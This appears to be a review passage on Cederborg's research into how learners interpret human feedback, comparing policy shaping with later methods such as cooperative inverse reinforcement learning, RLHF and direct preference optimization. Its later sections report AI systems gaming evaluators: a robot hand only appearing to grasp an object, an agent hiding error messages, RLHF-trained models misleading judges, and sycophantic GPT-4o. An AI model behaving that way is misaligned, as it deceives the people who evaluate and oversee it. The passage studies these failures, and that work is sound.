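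One of the NIPS reviewers of *Policy Shaping* objected that counting labels turns them into values. The authors replied that they use the count only to estimate whether an action is right and never mix it with the learner's estimates of future reward, and that this separation prevents the loops. Another reviewer raised a harder case. An animal trainer who wants a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Approaching the chain is "right" at first but later earns nothing, which a single fixed accuracy $C$ describes badly. The authors answered that early labels would still guide the learner towards the chain and that its own experience would then teach it to pull the chain, but this works only if the environment itself rewards pulling.

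### Human teachers and an oracle

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers from around the campus. They expected people's feedback to be useful, but less useful than that of an *oracle*, a simulated teacher that knew how to win.

The task was a small Pac-Man game. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, lost 500 if the ghost caught him, and lost a point with every step. Each volunteer played for five minutes, practised giving feedback on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos of games on different boards (board 2 and board 3). Pac-Man paused after each move so that the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing.

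The experimenters had played the recorded games, so every teacher judged the same actions, and differences in results could not come from one teacher seeing a more instructive game. But nobody taught a learner live. Teachers could not watch Pac-Man respond to their criticism, and they could not become discouraged, or ease off as it improved. Cederborg treats all of these elsewhere as important influences on feedback.

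The team then gave each set of judgements to a Q-learning program with policy shaping, with $C$ fixed at 0.7, and let it play 1,000 games. They measured the program's average performance over all the games, which is higher when the program learns faster. They would have learned little from its final performance, because Q-learning eventually finds the best strategy on these boards even without a teacher.

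To build the oracle, they used Q-learning to find one strategy that always won. The oracle approved of an action if it matched this strategy and disapproved if it did not. It gave no feedback on actions that had never come up during Q-learning.

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 ± 2.3 | 354 ± 7.2 |
| Oracle | 444 ± 2.0 | 372 ± 5.3 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 ± 1.1 | 413 ± 4.0 |
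| People told that silence means "good" | 447 ± 1.8 | 371 ± 5.3 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 ± 1.8 | 410 ± 5.6 |

When people were given no instructions about silence, their feedback improved on the unaided learner by twice as much as the oracle's did on board 2, and by more than three times as much on board 3. Cederborg and colleagues found that the oracle had marked some good moves as bad because they belonged to a different way of winning, while people could approve of several good strategies. The oracle's feedback was still better than none because it was correct when only one move would escape the ghost.

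The human teachers beat an oracle that was seriously handicapped because it did not approve of every move that kept a win possible. An oracle that did would have been a fairer opponent, but the team did not test one. Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2013 experiments. Where a state had several best actions, they added a small penalty to all but one, so that a teacher with a single strategy in mind was never wrong.

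The 2015 formula also makes better use of teachers who approve of more than one move. The 2013 formula treated each state as having only one best action, so praise for one move counted against the others. Suppose two moves have net approvals of +5 and +2 and $C$ is 0.7. The 2013 formula favours the first by almost 13 to 1. The 2015 formula gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.84 of being good, and leaves the choice mostly to Q-learning.

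The margins of error in the table are too narrow as a guide to how other teachers would do. They are 95 percent confidence intervals that count each run of 1,000 games as a separate observation, and the 26 teachers account for 780 runs, 30 with each person's data. Extra runs with the same person's data average out randomness in the learning program, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about other teachers. If all the variation between runs came from differences between teachers, the margins for people without instructions about silence would be roughly ±6 on board 2 and ±23 on board 3. The averages would still be clearly above the oracle's, so this result looks solid for these boards and this oracle.

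It is less clear how much the experiment shows about learning what a teacher wants. The learner received the game's points throughout and would have mastered the game without help. The teachers helped it reach a goal the programmers had already specified. In the apartment, where there is no such score, the learner would have to learn the goal itself from the feedback.

### When the teacher presses nothing

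On average, the volunteers pressed neither button for 30 percent of the actions. Cederborg and colleagues suspected that people mean something by staying silent, and that instructions could change what they mean by it.

After the practice session, the team had split the volunteers into two groups of 13, balanced for skill at the game, how much feedback they gave and how positive it was. Once the volunteers had judged the videos of boards 2 and 3, the team told one group that Pac-Man would now take silence to mean it had made no mistake. This group was to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "c" only when they were sure that a move was the best. The team told the other group that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and that they should press "c" for reasonably good moves and "b" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same two games again, mirrored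 so that the videos looked new.

The table shows that telling people silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, while telling them it meant "bad" made little difference. A likely reason is that the learner used for these scores ignored silence. People who can show approval of a decent move by staying silent stop pressing "c", so the learner misses most of their approval.

The new instructions always came second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with the first viewing. The group told that silence meant "bad" scored almost the same as the volunteers had the first time, which suggests the order mattered little. The small groups are a bigger worry because, if most of the variation came from differences between teachers, chance could account for the gap between the two groups, which was 12 points on board 2 and 39 on board 3.

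Cederborg and colleagues next kept the teachers' data fixed and changed how the program interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval improved learning on both boards, even with data from teachers who had just been told that silence would mean "bad".

One explanation is that people use silence to mean "fine" so naturally that a sentence of instructions cannot override the habit. Another is that the learner used the recorded games as demonstrations. The experimenters played them much better than a random player, who almost always dies. When the team replaced all the human feedback with "good" for every recorded action, the learner did significantly better than with "bad" for every one. With $C$ at 0.7, an action that counts as approved once has a 0.7 probability of being good, while an action that never appeared in the videos stays at 0.5. A learner that treats silence as approval therefore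 tends to copy the recorded player, which would help it even if the teacher's silence meant nothing. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this contributed to the result and that they would need other games to separate the two explanations.

In an experiment with a different task, silence more often meant "wrong". In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. Of 227 trainers, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and ignored incorrect ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, and only 6 mainly punished mistakes and stayed silent when the dog was right. A learner that always took silence to mean "good" would have misinterpreted more than half of these trainers.

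Loftin and colleagues' program represents a trainer's habits with two numbers, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, the probabilities of staying silent after a move that the trainer considers right or wrong. If the trainer misjudges a move with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of silence is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- \quad\text{after a correct move, and}\quad \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^- \quad\text{after an incorrect one.}$$

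A trainer might stay silent after 10 percent of the moves she thinks are right and 80 percent of those she thinks are wrong, and misjudge one move in ten. The probability of silence is then 0.17 after a correct move and 0.73 after an incorrect one, so her silence is strong evidence that the move was wrong. If she stayed silent equally often in both cases, her silence would be no evidence either way.

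The program can infer these habits while it learns the task. Once explicit feedback has shown which way the dog should run for one rat, the program can check whether the trainer's earlier silences for that rat followed right or wrong moves, then interpret silence the same way for other rats. In a study with amateur dog trainers, programs that inferred the trainer's habits mastered the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that did not.

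Cederborg and colleagues had a similar aim, and collected their own data partly so that a learner could later work out what silence meant for each teacher. But even one person's silence can vary in meaning. In the survey, Cederborg points out that a teacher may stop pressing buttons because she is satisfied, has decided the robot is hopeless, is bored, or is distracted. The button data look the same in all four cases, so he suggests that the robot also watch her face and gaze.

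## How the work relates to later alignment methods

A robot that watches its teacher's face has to work out what a smile means. The teacher may be pleased with the robot, being polite, or feeling sorry for it. In the 2017 survey, Cederborg asks whether a learner should maximise smiles minus frowns, and proposes an experiment that could help answer such questions. A robot would perform a fixed series of successes, failures and near-disasters while researchers recorded how people looked and sounded as they watched each event.

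The survey keeps the 2014 article's thesis that every learning algorithm rests on an interpretation of the teacher, even if its designers never thought about it. Suppose a teacher eats candy in front of the television, which predictably damages her teeth. A program that models her as pursuing a goal with occasional errors might conclude that damaged teeth are the goal. A robot that then found a more efficient way to damage teeth would have fundamentally misunderstood what she wants. People also act within limits that a machine may not share. Someone who keeps her passwords on notes beside the computer probably does so because she can't remember them all, not because she wants visitors to read them.

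Cederborg limits the survey to learners that try to do what one human teacher wants, and leaves out machines that use people to get something else, such as rewards. He illustrates the difference with chimpanzees. When a person points to hidden food, a chimpanzee looks there but does not search there first, because it doesn't assume that the person is trying to help. If the person seems to want the food and fails to reach it, the chimpanzee understands and favours that place. Cederborg wants artificial learners to assume, as the chimpanzee does not, that they and the teacher are working on the same project.

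### Two references from AI safety

By 2017 Cederborg was also reading about the risks of advanced AI. He describes the survey's subject as value learning from a single human teacher, using terms from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He later singled out the survey's references 32 and 46 as useful background.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues (reference 32), considers robots that estimate their owners' preferences and can ignore orders that look like mistakes. It shows that such a robot can disobey too much if its model of its owner has missing features. For example, an owner might tell the robot not to throw out a stained tablecloth that her grandmother made. If the robot's model has no place for sentimental value, her order looks irrational, and the robot may wrongly overrule her. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should look for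 signs of a bad model and obey more when it finds them. Cederborg adds that the robot may also have misunderstood the order itself, in which case it should be slower to carry out anything strange. A robot that notices only that something is wrong may not know whether to obey more or less.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017, reference 46), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a person's attempt to switch off a robot as evidence that the robot is wrong about what she wants, provided she is reasonably rational and well informed. Cederborg applies the idea more widely. A teacher who takes a tool from a robot may want to stop it or may just need the tool, and her expression could help the robot tell which.

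### Who used the work

Few papers on later alignment methods cite Cederborg's own papers, and many of those that do have close ties to Georgia Tech. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2018) cites the 2013 and 2015 policy-shaping papers together as the framework it builds on. Ordinary policy shaping learns nothing about situations that the teacher has not labelled. Harrison and colleagues therefore trained a translation network to connect explanations of moves in Frogger with the situations they described, so that the advice could be used on new maps. On maps where each space had a 50 percent chance of an obstacle, only the learners with this language model reached a stable policy within 25,000 games. The explanations came from a partly artificial grammar, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work with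 the way people really talk.

Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, cite the 2015 experiment for its work on silence, then compare policy shaping with their own method. When a person says "go right", their program keeps going right for a while. People found it less frustrating than policy shaping, and it learned faster from less instruction. Krening and Feigh also raise an objection that applies to the Pac-Man experiment. If a programmer has supplied a reward function, the learner may follow the teacher at first but eventually drop her way of doing the task for one that earns more reward.

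Krening, Feigh, Harrison and Riedl had all written an earlier paper with Isbell and Thomaz, Cederborg's co-authors, so these citations come from a small group of connected researchers. A broader survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), lists both the 2014 formalism and the 2015 experiment in its bibliography.

Later researchers took up policy shaping itself more widely, but usually credited Griffith and colleagues. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended it with neural networks that can generalise between similar situations. They let several actions in a state be good at once, as the 2015 formula did, and their simulated teacher approves of any action whose estimated value is within 2.5 percent of the best, which avoids the main weakness of the Pac-Man oracle. They don't cite the 2015 paper, even though Thomaz worked on both.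 With so few links to later work, there is no good case that Cederborg's papers shaped modern training from human feedback, and the resemblances below are only parallels.

### Two later formalisms

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell describe a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

$$R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta),$$

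which depends on the state of the world, the human's action, the robot's action and a fixed parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot has to infer $\theta$ from what she does, much as the learner in the 2014 formalism has to infer the teacher's utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to turn the game into a planning problem in which part of the world's state is hidden. Cederborg makes a similar comparison in the survey. Planners once assumed that they knew how the world worked and later let their programs revise that knowledge, and he wants learners to revise their interpretation of the teacher in the same way.

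Cederborg and Oudeyer treat the process that turns a teacher's wishes into signals as an unknown fact about her, whereas the cooperative game treats her as a player, and a solution specifies the best policy for her as well as for the robot. Her policy may include giving a demonstration that is inefficient but easy to learn from. A robot that relies on this solution needs the human to roughly follow her part of it, and the people who trained Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs did not teach in the way that a reward-maximising learner required. The later steps of the 2014 formalism also allow for a teacher who is misinformed or has no complete utility function, but the 2016 game gives her a fixed $\theta$ and assumes that she knows it. In his survey, Cederborg particularly likes that the robot in the game maximises the human's reward without adopting her tastes. If she likes television, the robot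 would help her enjoy it rather than start watching television itself.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, come closer to the breadth of the 2014 article by Cederborg and Oudeyer. Jeon and colleagues cover demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off. They treat each as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$, and assume that people choose options with better consequences more often:

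$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward function the robot is trying to learn, $\psi$ translates an option into robot behaviour $\xi$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person. For the off switch, the person can press it or leave it alone, and $\psi$ translates these options into the robot stopping or carrying on. The formula has the same form as the one in the 2011 program that Cederborg wrote with Lopes and Oudeyer.

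A designer who uses this formula must supply the options and the translation. If the translation for the plus button is "do more of this", a press meant to cheer up a sad-looking robot will count as praise or noise. The 2014 formalism can represent such a press, because the process behind the signals can take any form, but designers must still think of the candidate processes. Researchers who start from inverse reinforcement learning and want to add new kinds of evidence could easily have reached either formalism independently.

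### What feedback is about

Policy shaping treats a label as a judgement on an action, so the same move in the same place should earn the same label whatever the learner did earlier. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. People learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it perform at that level twice. On the third run, every dog took the same safe but slow detour. People gave feedback on each step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

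MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner would usually do:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}$ is again the expected future reward after the action, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total under the learner's current policy $\pi$. To see what this predicts, suppose that the shortest safe route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk across the green cells 0. (These values are invented. The responses are the real averages for the first step of the third run.)

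| The dog's usual behaviour | Predicted advantage of the detour | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: crosses the green cells | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright: takes the detour | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good: takes the shortest safe route | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

Trainers of a bad dog praised the same action that trainers of the other dogs punished, which is a serious problem for any method that assumes every label is equally likely to be correct. The feedback doesn't perfectly match the advantage either, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior. A dog that repeated its usual detour should have earned about zero, yet its trainers punished it. Perhaps people judge an action partly against the learner's habits and partly against what they wanted it to do.

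Cederborg and Oudeyer had raised a similar possibility in 2014, describing a teacher who compares an action with the robot's previous seven actions. MacGlashan and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues but not Cederborg, who describes their experiment in his survey. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage and changes the policy directly. One of the co-authors used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes.

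When a teacher chooses between two options, the learner at least knows what she was comparing. In the survey, Cederborg recommends such choices when demonstrations mislead. One study he reviews found that some aggressive drivers believe they drive defensively and want a car that does too. A car that imitated them would learn to drive aggressively, but they can still choose the calmer of two drives.

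Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a starting point for much of modern RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The program fitted a *reward model* $\hat r$, a learned function that predicts such choices:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

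where $\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first clip. The learner then practised to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences treats an evaluator's choice between two clips as evidence about a reward function, which is close to how Cederborg thinks of feedback. But the learner then maximises the estimated reward, even where the estimate is wrong. Because the reward comes from a model rather than from each press of a button, the learner no longer gains from some of the tricks in his survey, such as learning slowly or driving the teacher away. It can still gain by hiding a mistake if the evaluator prefers the clip in which she can't see it. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand had moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp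 the object.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. The program sees a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and adjusts a language model to make the preferred answer relatively more likely. This looks like policy shaping, since the judgements change the policy directly. The mathematics is also similar up to a point. The policy that direct preference optimization aims for is

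$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward that would explain people's choices, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. Policy shaping also multiplies an existing action probability by a factor from feedback.

However, policy shaping's factor is the probability that an action is good, so it can never exceed 1, no matter how much praise the action receives. The factor in direct preference optimization has no such limit, because it comes from a reward function that the method implicitly maximises. Direct preference optimization also uses feedback about which of two whole answers is better, whereas a policy-shaping label marks a single action as right or wrong. Both methods make a mistaken behaviour more likely if the teacher cannot see the mistake and approves of the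 result.

### Approval in deployed systems

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a trial had liked the new model, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

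A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to hear, and the click alone doesn't show which. Cederborg warned about this kind of misinterpretation. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case isn't a clean test of his warning, but other research also supports it. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers more highly.

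Leon Lang and colleagues studied hidden mistakes mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and hides the error messages from its evaluator, much like a robot that sweeps dust under the rug. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF favours policies that make performance look better than it is, or that sacrifice performance to make a good impression. If the learner knows what the evaluator could see, it can sometimes recover what she wants, but in other cases several reward functions fit her feedback equally well. Cederborg and Oudeyer's fourth step, in which the learner estimates what the teacher can see, is a similar remedy with the same limit.

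The problem also appears with real evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models more often convinced people that their answers were correct, without getting better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for programming.

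One response is to give evaluators more information before they judge. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had evaluators rate an AI shopping assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of what the advice led to. Models trained on these ratings misled customers less than models trained on immediate ratings. This is a small practical step towards informed preferences, though it covers only the consequences that the simulation predicts correctly.

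### From one teacher to a group

In the Pac-Man experiment, Cederborg and colleagues trained a separate learner on each person's feedback. Companies usually pool many people's judgements instead. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained one reward model on the choices of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73 percent of comparisons. Such a model can treat a real difference in what people want as noise. It also has no single teacher whose habits it could learn or whose informed preferences would define success.

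Language models have much of the background knowledge that Cederborg's robots lacked, and they can ask what someone means. They can also get approval by giving a fluent but false explanation, which a simulated hand could not do. Cederborg warned of a different risk when he reviewed a proposal to teach machines values through stories. Heroes often take drastic and dangerous steps to protect themselves, and a machine might learn that this is acceptable.

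Cederborg later wrote about the goals of AI on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. He calls this work "Alignment Target Analysis" in his profile there. He worries about an AI that successfully pursues a badly chosen goal, and especially about one that acts for a group. His academic work hardly touched on this, because it defined success by one person's wishes.

Informed preferences, like *coherent extrapolated volition*, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should do, are based on what people would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky also considers what they would want if they thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and his AI would act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. His proposal therefore needs a way to combine different people's wishes. The 2014 definition does not include one because it was a test of whether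 a robot had served its teacher.

Cederborg connects the two periods through human morality, recommending the survey's discussion of Michael Tomasello's *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) as background to his later work. Tomasello argues that moral rules grew out of joint projects such as hunting, and later helped members of large tribes recognise one another and work together. In the survey, Cederborg used the part about cooperation and set aside punishment and the other ways people manage conflict, because a learner and its teacher have the same goal, while members of a group often do not. He now argues that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. The 2014 example of the guard robot has no such safeguard for Bill, the man Steve wants revenge on.
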